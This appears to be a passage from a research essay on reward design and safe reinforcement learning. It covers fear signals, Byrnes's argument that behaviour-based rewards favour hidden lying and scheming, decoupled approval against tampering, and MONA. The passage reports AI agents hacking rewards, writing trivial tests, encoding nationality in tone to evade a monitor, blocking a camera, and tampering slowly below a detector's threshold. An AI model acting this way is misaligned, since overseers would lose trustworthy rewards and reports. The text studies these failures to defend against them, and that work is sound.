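The agent also has to experience some catastrophes before it can learn from them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) instead gave an agent a few example sequences of images leading to danger. The similarity between these examples and the agent's recent experience determined an internal fear signal. The agent learned to avoid situations that would end its life, although the environment gave no punishment for dying. Changing the fear threshold produced a range of behaviours that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders. The agent learned from examples much as Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned from videotapes, but the monkeys were selective about what they learned to fear, whereas the designer chose the agent's examples.

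### A separate system for fear

Intrinsic fear changes the values an agent learns. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, propose an agent in which fear also affects its choices directly. An ordinary learning system estimates $Q(s,a)$ from rewards and punishments together. A separate Pavlovian system learns only how much pain $p$ to expect in each situation:

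$$V_p(s)\leftarrow V_p(s)+\alpha\,\big[p+\gamma V_p(s')-V_p(s)\big].$$

The learning rate is $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ discounts pain that is further away. The agent has built-in withdrawal actions, and the expected pain makes it more likely to choose them. Its tendency to choose action $a$ is

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\omega)\,Q(s,a)+\omega\,V_p(s)\,\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is a withdrawal}],$$

where the last factor is 1 for withdrawal and 0 for anything else. Suppose advancing has a learned value of 0.6, withdrawing has a value of 0.2 and the expected pain is 0.5. With a fear weight $\omega$ of 0.1, advancing scores 0.54 and withdrawing 0.23. With a weight of 0.5, advancing scores 0.30 and withdrawing 0.35, so the agent tends to retreat even though its learned values favour going forward.

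In simulations, an agent crossed a grid with painful squares to reach a goal. When fear had a fixed weight of 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than with no fear but took more steps. At 0.9, it took so long to find the goal that it suffered more pain along the way. Mahajan and colleagues then let the weight follow a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, an idea taken from Pearce and Hall's theory of attention. Fear had more influence while outcomes were surprising and less as the agent learned what to expect. This version was almost as safe as the one with a fixed weight of 0.5 and much more efficient.

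The researchers tuned the flexible weight separately for each environment, so the simulations show that a good setting exists but not that an agent would find it. The "innate" withdrawal actions came from earlier training in the same grid with only punishments. The expected pain and the error average both started at zero, so fear offered no protection on the first encounter with danger.

Predicting pain separately from reward preserves information that a single value would lose. If an action causes 0.5 of pain and then brings a reward of 1, its net value is about 0.5, and the ordinary system has no reason to avoid it. The Pavlovian system still predicts the full 0.5 of pain, however large the reward. But if everything becomes predictable, the flexible weight falls towards zero and that prediction no longer affects the agent's choices. The agent would then accept any harm that reliably led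 to a larger reward. That may suit an animal that must sometimes walk over thorns to reach food, but a designer who wants an agent never to sacrifice someone's safety for reward would need a different rule.

Mahajan and colleagues also tested 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a coloured jellyfish appeared, and the participant had to touch it or pull away. The right choice depended on the colour and prevented an electric shock 80% of the time. For two of the four colours, the choice made no difference during the first half. Participants received 89 shocks on average, where random choices would be expected to produce 120 and perfect ones 66. A model with a flexible fear weight fitted their choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed weight, but the direct measures of a bias towards withdrawal showed no significant effect. Uncertainty only decreased during the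 experiment, so the better fit could also reflect something else that changed with practice.

The evidence does not show that a second system is necessary, and Mahajan and colleagues accept that a single system more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, compare the fear system with a method that maximizes reward while keeping expected total harm, measured separately, below a fixed limit. This limit can stop an agent from accepting more harm in exchange for large rewards, but it requires an explicit, measurable signal of that harm. They also warn that built-in fears can spread too widely or persist after an environment has become safer.

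### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

A designer can easily measure whether an agent has fallen off a hill, but not whether it has deceived someone. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that researchers have neglected the question of what to reward. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function and the rest on maximizing it. The choice can completely change what an agent learns. For example, a program that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing would become an expert at losing if the two numbers were swapped.

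Byrnes's main example is a punishment for lying. The reward function can punish only the lies it detects, so in practice it punishes getting caught. Suppose every lie earns the agent a reward of 1, and detection brings a punishment of 10. If the probability of detection is $q$, a lie earns $1-10q$ on average, which is positive when $q$ is below 10%. An agent that learns to hide all but 1% of its lies earns an average of 0.9 more per lie than it would by being honest. A larger punishment lowers the 10% threshold but does not remove the incentive to hide.

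If the trainer caught every lie, "avoid lying" and "avoid getting caught" would fit the training equally well, like "go right" and "get the coin" in CoinRun. The agent's inductive biases would then determine which it learned. But each undetected lie that earns reward favours "avoid getting caught". The problem is therefore most serious for an agent that trains for a long time and deceives well enough to discover such lies.

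In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes extends the argument to every reward function that depends only on an agent's behaviour and its effects in the world, which includes nearly all those in the research literature. He predicts that such rewards will eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do harm unnoticed. He thinks this also applies to future language models if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. He bases the prediction on the structure of the incentives, not on experiments, and it depends on some misbehaviour escaping detection.

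In the comments on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a reader suggested starting with trustworthy humans and using each aligned assistant to help oversee the next AI, so that detection might improve as fast as the ability to deceive. Byrnes agreed that this was a valid objection to what he had written and revised the section, although he doubts the approach for other reasons. In his proposal for a new research field, Byrnes had pointed out that people learn to drive faster than AI does. Readers objected that people benefit from evolution, years of everyday experience and roads designed for human drivers, so the comparison is weak evidence about reward functions. This objection weakens one reason for studying brains but does not affect the argument about lying.

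### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes instead proposes a reward function that also depends on what the agent is thinking. He argues that human compassion works this way, since the thought of a distant friend suffering is unpleasant even if nobody will ever know whether we helped.

In his example, genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that one is hiding behind the sofa. If a spider were punishing only when seen, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would learn that hidden spiders are harmless. A learned predictor like the one for salt avoids this problem because it also responds to the thought of a hidden spider, and can then trigger a real punishment.

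A designer could do something similar by training a detector on an AI's internal activity during known lies, then punishing the AI whenever the detector responds, even if no human notices the lie. But a reader objected that Byrnes's argument also applies to any imperfect reward of this kind. In the lying example, $q$ would become the probability that the detector responds to a deceptive thought, and the agent could gain by deceiving in a way the detector misses. Byrnes agreed that the argument applies to at least some rewards that depend on thoughts. Such rewards still have an advantage when the detector picks up what an outside observer cannot, but training against the detector may gradually remove that advantage.

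Another reader proposed searching for good reward functions in simulations where many agents interact, much as Singh and colleagues did in their grid. Byrnes replied that a better search is useless if every reward function in the set leads to dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers first need a theory that identifies a set containing some safe reward functions, and that trial and error could then adjust the details. Even then, an agent that had learned compassion in a simulation might feel it for other AIs and not for people.

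### LeCun's hardwired costs

The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed another way to build in motives in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). An agent would have an intrinsic cost module, which computes its present discomfort by rules that learning cannot change. A trainable critic would predict future discomfort. The agent would imagine the results of different actions and choose those with the lowest expected cost. The intrinsic cost acts as a reward function with the sign reversed, and the critic acts as a value function.

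Such an agent could respond to a change in its needs as the salt-starved rats did, if the costs it assigned to imagined situations changed with those needs. Mahajan and colleagues' agent cannot do this because it stores its values and does not plan. Keeping the cost rules fixed also prevents training from gradually weakening them, but the critic may still predict costs incorrectly in new situations.

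Fixed rules are harder to write for things that no sensor detects directly. A low battery or a damaged motor has a known sensor, but the suffering of a person nearby does not. If the cost module has to find that suffering in a learned model of the world, it faces the difficulty that Turner described for genes. Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis of these modules cursory and flawed, but credits him for proposing something when most researchers in the field do not.

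### Reward from written principles

Language models let a developer specify in words what to reward. The developer can write a principle such as "do not deceive the user", have one model grade another's answers against it, and use the grades as the reward. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* mentions Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its models should behave, as a source of such principles. The grader learned what "deceive" means from a large amount of text, so the developer does not need to know which of the grader's units encode the concept or to supply a crude sensory sign of it.

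This removes much of the practical obstacle in Turner's argument. Unlike detectors such as those in the brainstem, the grader can also recognize cases the developer never thought of, such as a technically true answer meant to mislead.

However, the principle refers to a concept in the grader, and training has to produce the corresponding motive in another model. Even if both have the same concept of honesty, the trained model could learn to be honest, to sound honest or to satisfy this particular grader. All three motives earn the same grades until the grader makes mistakes, which favour the third. Such mistakes should be expected because learned graders have systematic flaws.

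A grader that reads only the final answer also gives a reward based on behaviour. If a model falsely reports that it tested a program, the grader needs a record of the work to detect this. Showing the grader the model's written reasoning would make the reward depend partly on something like thoughts, but the model might then learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable. The studies of arithmetic and misleading hints found that a model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer.

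The commenter argues that pretraining gives a language model a range of possible behaviours, and that reinforcement learning selects among them without directly choosing the goals behind them. This is more hopeful than Byrnes's case of an agent that learns everything from reward, because honesty is already among the model's available dispositions and may be easy to strengthen. However, the dispositions that emergent misalignment strengthens are also already available and may be easy to strengthen too. Developers can name the disposition they want in written principles, but whether the model acquires it still depends on which disposition best explains the rewards and which is easiest to learn.

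## Limiting when and how far reward changes values

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from a reward only if the reward changes what the agent values. Without altering the reward function, a designer can choose which rewards cause an update and how many earlier actions each update affects.

### A gate on value updates

In temporal-difference learning, the value $V$ of a situation moves toward the reward $r$ plus the discounted value $V'$ of the next situation. Adding a gate $g$ gives

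$$V \leftarrow V+\alpha\,g\,\big(r+\gamma V'-V\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount. The gate is open ($g=1$) only in situations the designer chooses. When it is closed ($g=0$), the agent still acts on its values, but rewards no longer change them. The critical period in which a chick imprints works like a gate that closes with age.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each lie and loses 10 if caught, and its trainer catches every lie in the 5% of tasks that get a thorough audit and none in the rest. If the gate is always open, a lie is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent learns to lie. If the gate opens only during audits, the learned value of lying approaches −9, and successful lies elsewhere no longer raise it. However, this prevents lying in unaudited tasks only if the agent applies the lesson there too. If it can tell which tasks are audited, "don't lie during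 audits" fits the updates just as well as "don't lie".

### Too many updates and too few

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers such gates for a hypothetical future AI that learns the way he thinks brains do. One learning algorithm builds the AI's model of the world, and another adjusts its desires to fit the reward function. In people, for example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes their model of the world, while finding a new activity pleasant changes their desires. The AI has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but a designer could stop its desires from updating at least some of the time.

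Unless we limit how far reward changes an AI's values, its desires come to match the reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, if human feedback counts as reward, a capable AI could learn to force people to give good feedback by kidnapping their families.

Too few updates, or under-sculpting, cause different problems, such as making the AI's values depend on the order of its experiences. Suppose a situation's value starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the AI visits twice, receiving a reward of 1 on one visit and nothing on the other. The value ends at 0.25 if the reward comes first and at 0.5 if it comes second. Each further visit would halve this difference if the reward were the same in both cases, but closing the gate makes the difference permanent.

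An AI might also limit its own updates by avoiding experiences that would change its desires, as people avoid cigarettes so they don't become addicted. This could keep its good values from being corrupted or its bad ones from being corrected.

Byrnes considers shifting concepts a more serious problem. Suppose a designer finds the concept of human flourishing in an AI's network, makes it highly desirable and prevents other desires from becoming as strong. The AI keeps learning about the world, so the concept keeps changing. Eventually the AI encounters a case that fits some of the concept's associations but not others, such as talking an unhappy fundamentalist out of their religion. A person would think it over and consult their own moral reactions. An AI without such reactions might form a preference almost at random, reject every option, or develop new concepts that it doesn't value.

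Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When we ask whether something counts as flourishing, we draw on all our moral reactions, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. Language models can already judge strange science-fiction scenarios sensibly, but Byrnes replies that their training text contains many such stories, along with people's reactions to them.

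On this view, too few updates cause goal misgeneralization, and too many lead the AI to exploit flaws in the reward. Byrnes does not offer a solution. A commenter pointed out that an AI can have both problems at once, so there may be no safe amount of updating in between.

### Why stopping early does not select the right updates

The simplest limit is to permanently stop reward from changing an agent's values after a set amount of training. This is a form of early stopping, a standard remedy for overfitting that works because networks often learn a broad pattern before they start fitting noise. It would produce an honest agent only if the agent learned honesty before it learned the flaws in the reward.

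Byrnes doubts this would happen. "Don't mislead people" is not clearly simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require the agent to model what other people believe. He expects the agent to first learn to avoid getting caught, because people get annoyed as a direct result of catching it.

Stopping earlier may not help either. In the two-cue learner, the strong cue outweighed the weak one by nine to one after every joint trial. If visible annoyance is the strong cue and the fact of having misled someone is the weak one, stopping early makes the learning weaker but still ties it mostly to annoyance. A gate can change what is learned only if it selects updates by the situation in which they occur.

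### A gate that opens when people are present

Byrnes suggests that human compassion depends on a selective gate on when reward changes values. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers to buy your spouse a bubble tea if you press a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever find out. Byrnes thinks he would refuse however often the offer came, whereas an agent that benefited from every undetected harm would learn to accept.

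Part of his explanation is that the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant, an example of a reward that depends on thoughts. But something must also keep this reaction from fading, since a person never sees or hears the aliens. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a mechanism in which innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and other signs of people, and train a predictor to find the related concepts in the cortex. The predictor updates only while the person attends to real sensory input from someone present. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts about people.

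Without the gate, thoughts of absent friends would gradually weaken the response, just as idle thoughts of salt would weaken the salt predictor. With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty such thoughts would reduce an output of 1 to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

The gate also has to be coordinated with attention. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, an ungated predictor could associate Taylor Swift with fear. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem first draws attention to the spider, so that the predictor learns from thoughts about the spider instead.

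This account of compassion is a hypothesis. Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors but less confident about the gate, and he calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative. He suggests several ways the brain could switch off the updates but says he doesn't know which is right.

One commenter thought that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and that people behave well largely because they depend on others and usually get caught when they behave badly. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to argue that such motives are possible, not to estimate how common they are.

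Another reply was that culture and reasoning also shape moral values. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. Utilitarian concern for distant strangers came much later, through argument, and some people have heard these arguments so often that they now feel the concern viscerally. Byrnes answered that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to. Moral movements also draw on innate motives such as compassion and indignation, which is why nobody campaigns for arbitrary goals such as trees having an even number of leaves.

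Slavery is hard to explain with a simple version of the gate, which would have been open whenever slave owners were with their slaves. The predictor can therefore be only part of the explanation for compassion. If arguments can also change people's values when they are alone, copying only this gate into an AI might prevent it from improving its values through reflection.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses three other ways copying human social drives in an AI could fail. The AI might care about the wrong set of beings. Human honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a much more capable AI. And the AI's desires about future outcomes might eventually overwhelm its desire to act virtuously.

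### Trapped priors

Blocking further learning preserves mistaken reactions as well as useful ones. For example, a person with a spider phobia may remain afraid after thousands of harmless encounters. An expectation that no longer changes in response to contrary experience is called a trapped prior.

Byrnes explains this with a predictor that can trigger the reaction it predicts. Let $\hat{s}$ be the predicted fear and $s$ the signal that trains the predictor. Normally the error $s-\hat{s}$ corrects a false alarm. But if the brainstem has no independent evidence about whether a garden spider is dangerous, it may use the prediction as the training signal. Then $s=\hat{s}$, so the error is zero whatever the spider does, and the predictor doesn't learn, just as if the gate were closed.

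Even a partial version of this can make a fear very persistent. Suppose the training signal is 90% prediction and 10% evidence that nothing bad happened. With a learning rate of 0.1, each harmless encounter then reduces the fear by 1% instead of 10%. After 20 encounters, a fear of 0.9 would fall only to 0.74, compared with 0.11 under ordinary learning.

Carefully designed exposure therapy can sometimes change such reactions, and Byrnes considers these reactions exceptions to how people usually learn. If a designer stops reward from changing a system's values before knowing whether those values are good, the risk is that they will be hard to correct even if they are bad.

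### How far back credit reaches

Eligibility traces, like the mark that a new flavour may leave in a mouse's amygdala, fade with time. If a trace shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step, a prediction error $\delta$ changes the value of the situation $k$ steps back by

$$\Delta V_{t-k}=\alpha\,(0.9)^k\,\delta .$$

An action 10 steps back receives 35% as much credit as the latest one, and an action 50 steps back receives about 0.5%. Learning a taste aversion across a delay of several hours would require credit to decay much more slowly.

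A fading trace slows learning about distant consequences but does not prevent it. If the same early action leads to the same reward 200 times, updates of 0.5% add up. Even without a trace, temporal-difference learning can carry value back to the early action one step at a time over repeated trials.

A discount factor of 0.9 permanently reduces the value of distant rewards. A reward of 1 received 50 steps later adds only about 0.005 to an action's value, but a reward of 200 would still add about 1. Only a strict cutoff guarantees that rewards beyond a certain point have no direct influence, and a designer who uses one needs another way to teach the agent to plan ahead.

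### Decoupled approval

One way to replace distant rewards is to have a supervisor judge each action by its likely long-term consequences. The agent then learns only from the supervisor's approval of the current step. But if the agent can tamper with the channel that carries the approval, it may learn to do that instead. To address this, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that the agent independently sample two actions from its policy, take one and ask for feedback on the other.

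Suppose the agent is equally likely to work, which deserves an approval of 1, or to tamper, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. If the agent always receives feedback on the action it took, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupling, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so both scores rise by an average of 5. Working then scores 6 and tampering 5, so working correctly ranks higher.

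In general, let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(k)$ the true approval and $c$ the amount added by tampering. Training changes the policy $\pi$ in proportion to the feedback, so the average change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always sum to one. Tampering therefore doesn't change the average update if it shifts the feedback for every possible question by the same amount. The guarantee fails if the agent can persuade its supervisor to favour a particular action.

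Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, and the agents could move the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
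| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which tampering could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% for decoupled approval matches the rate at which an agent with no reason to tamper disturbed the blocks. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and a short horizon, and decoupling added a smaller gain. Agents that received approval for their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not detour to reach the blocks.

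The tampering penalty came from a detector that had caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But an agent trained with this penalty learned to avoid getting caught by moving each block a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff in 46% of episodes.

The approval in these experiments came from a network trained with secure access to the true reward, so the supervisor was unusually accurate. A human supervisor would find it harder to judge each action's long-term consequences.

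### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to schemes that unfold over several steps. In an ordinary agent, each action receives credit for all the rewards that follow. Under Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), it receives only its immediate reward $r_t$ and an overseer's approval $A_t$, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later:

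$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t+A_t .$$

The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer recognizes each step as useful. It gets no reward for preparing a trick that will work later unless the overseer approves of the preparation itself. This holds even if the overseer doesn't recognize the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct and valid, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training also gave the test-writing step credit for the later score on the code, so the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. MONA gave the test-writing step credit only for the rating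 of the tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second environment, a model summarized a loan application, then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In the data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while positive or negative cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and then used the tone to decide. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The same change did not sharply reduce the performance of the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

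The researchers once reversed the monitor's sign by accident, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone, which means the monitor had not caused the concealment. The researchers suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, and that this affected what it tried during training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera first and then pushing in two boxes. The reward for the second box equaled the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasted at most 50, so cheating increased the total reward whenever the agent had time to finish. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites the original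 team's released data, in which a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Each of these environments was designed to allow a multi-step trick. MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step, such as writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. It also does not remove motives the model already has. A model that already tends to cheat may continue to do so, although training no longer rewards it for setting up future cheating.

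### What approval costs and where it can fail

MONA would learn the best possible strategy if the overseer had perfect foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert. But it may miss a strategy whose value no overseer can foresee. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

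A designer can let the agent learn from rewards up to a few steps ahead, but no further. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped when the approval was inaccurate but also made cheating more likely. Because MONA may reduce performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to try better monitoring first and to consider MONA when they cannot rely on detecting bad behaviour.

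The approval also must not depend on what happens after an action. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval. The trained model learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality in its decisions, so the cheating returned. A prediction market could cause the same problem if traders correctly predicted that a biased summary would score well.

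Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with two classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The approval was the difference between their estimates. The best reported agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the result does not establish that learned approval is safe. Longer training could make the agent more capable, bring back the cheating, or both.

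Another way to change credit assignment is to keep later scores but combine them differently. When a model scores each step of a solution, ordinary training adds up the scores of the steps that follow. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes work that identifies this sum as a major cause of cheating and uses the lowest later score instead. Suppose three steps have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Adding ten easy steps scored 0.9 raises the total from 1.9 to 10.9, but the minimum stays at 0.2. The survey reports that this change substantially reduced cheating. Adding easy steps no longer helps the model, but a wrong step that the scoring model mistakes for a good one can still earn full credit.

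## Training data and objectives that separate confounded cues

Limiting when reward changes an agent's values does not separate two cues that are always present together at those times. Every way of dividing the weight between these confounded cues fits the training data equally well, so only a bias or new data can determine which one the learner relies on.

Let the correct answer be +1 or −1. The intended cue always equals the correct answer, and a shortcut equals it in all but a share $\epsilon$ of the training cases. If the learner gives the intended cue a weight of $a$ and the shortcut a weight of $b$, its average squared error is

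$$L=(1-\epsilon)(1-a-b)^2+\epsilon\,(1-a+b)^2 .$$

The first term comes from cases where the cues agree, and the second from cases where they conflict. If the cues never conflict, the error is zero whenever $a+b=1$.

| Intended cue | Shortcut | Average error, no conflicts | Average error, 5% conflicts | Error on each conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
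| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.162 | 3.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 |

The third row shows the solution gradient descent reached in the two-cue example, if the strong cue is the shortcut. Further training would not change that solution if the cues never conflict, but when they conflict in 5% of examples, only the top row has no error.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained three networks to tell water birds from land birds in photographs, varying how often the background matched the bird. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 91.9% when the training backgrounds matched half the time, 73.8% when they matched 95% of the time and 38.4% when they always matched. But all three networks scored about 94% when the test backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The networks could recognize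 the birds, but the background outweighed the bird in their predictions.

These networks had already learned from a large collection of photographs, which probably helped. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on the kind of digit-and-vehicle pictures that Shah and colleagues used. When 1% of the training pictures broke the link between digit and vehicle, the vehicle could be read accurately from the networks' internal activity.

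### Examples that change one cue

The most direct remedy is to add training examples in which the cues conflict. A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example with only one cue changed. Its label changes if the edit alters the intended cue, but stays the same if the edit alters only the shortcut.

One language task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In a common dataset for this task, a model can use words such as "nobody" and "never" as a shortcut for detecting contradiction. For example, the first sentence might be "Children are playing on the beach" and the second "Nobody is on the beach", which contradicts it. If an editor changes only the first sentence, to "The beach is empty", the second follows from it but still contains "nobody".

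*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports results for such edits. A network that received only the second sentence, and so had nothing but shortcuts to use, scored 69% after ordinary training. After training on the original and edited pairs together, it scored 44%. Networks that received both sentences improved on edited pairs:

| Training pairs | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
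|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Sixty times as much ordinary data did not quite match the edits on edited pairs, though it was far better on the original ones.

Training on edited examples can also teach a network to ignore legitimate cues. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that several cues may be legitimate while editors change only a few of them. The others stay the same when the label changes, so in the edited pair they look like shortcuts.

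### Training on the worst group

If the data already contain some conflicts, a trainer can give them more influence. In the table above, a learner that relies entirely on the shortcut has an average error of only 0.2, which conceals an error of 4 on each conflict. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the error of the worst group instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

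Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The trainer defines the groups from a suspected shortcut. For the birds, each combination of bird and background is a group. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups that have had high losses.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training a large network to reduce its error on the worst-performing group often fails because the network can memorize the exceptions. In one training set of 4,795 bird photographs, only 56 showed a water bird on land. A network that memorizes all 56 has no training error left to reduce in that group, even if it still judges new birds by their background.

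The remedy was to prevent the network from fitting the training data perfectly. On the celebrity photographs, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst combination of sex and hair colour. With a penalty on large weights 1,000 times the usual one, group DRO scored 86.7%, but ordinary training fell to 37.8%, since a network that cannot fit every example fails on the rare ones first. Average accuracy was 93.5% with group DRO and 95.8% with ordinary training.

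### Looking for cues that work the same everywhere

Group DRO requires a label for the shortcut in every training example, whereas invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires only that the examples come from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate the idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with photographs of cows. If 80% of cows in one country and 90% in another stand on green pasture, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies by country, while the link between cows and their shape should stay the same.

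IRM looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_f\;\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(wf)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

$R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $f$ is the network's output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if making the network's answers slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in environment $e$.

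Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on the coloured digits that Pezeshki's group later used to study gradient starvation. The best score for a cue that is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Shape was right 75% of the time in both training environments, so its best score was 1.10 in both. Colour was right 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, so its best score was 1.39 in the first and 2.20 in the second. A network that relies on colour and uses a compromise score of 1.73 is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so IRM penalises it in both.

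Colour usually predicted the wrong label in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) reached 70.8% and 66.9%. Optimising for the worst training environment would not have solved this problem, because colour predicted the label more accurately than shape did in both training environments.

The theory behind IRM supports it less strongly than this result suggests. Its guarantee covers linear predictors, and the number of environments it needs grows with the size of the representation. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a predictor can incur almost no penalty and match the intended predictor on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinary network in a sufficiently different environment. Trainers most need help when the shortcut is strongly correlated with the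 label, but Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can do dramatically worse in that case.

### Retraining only the last layer

The bird networks recognized the birds but weighted the background too heavily. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced only the last layer, which combines the learned features into an answer. They trained the new layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. This takes minutes, and only the small set needs group labels.

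| Accuracy on the worst group | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxic online comments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Later researchers found that training a new last layer helped even when the groups in its training examples were not equal in size. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit came mainly from the new examples being better balanced than the original training set. When the balance was the same, retraining did not help. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis, that the benefit came from a quirk in how networks represent examples they have already seen. The new layer learns which cue to trust from examples where the cues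 conflict, as the learner in the table does.

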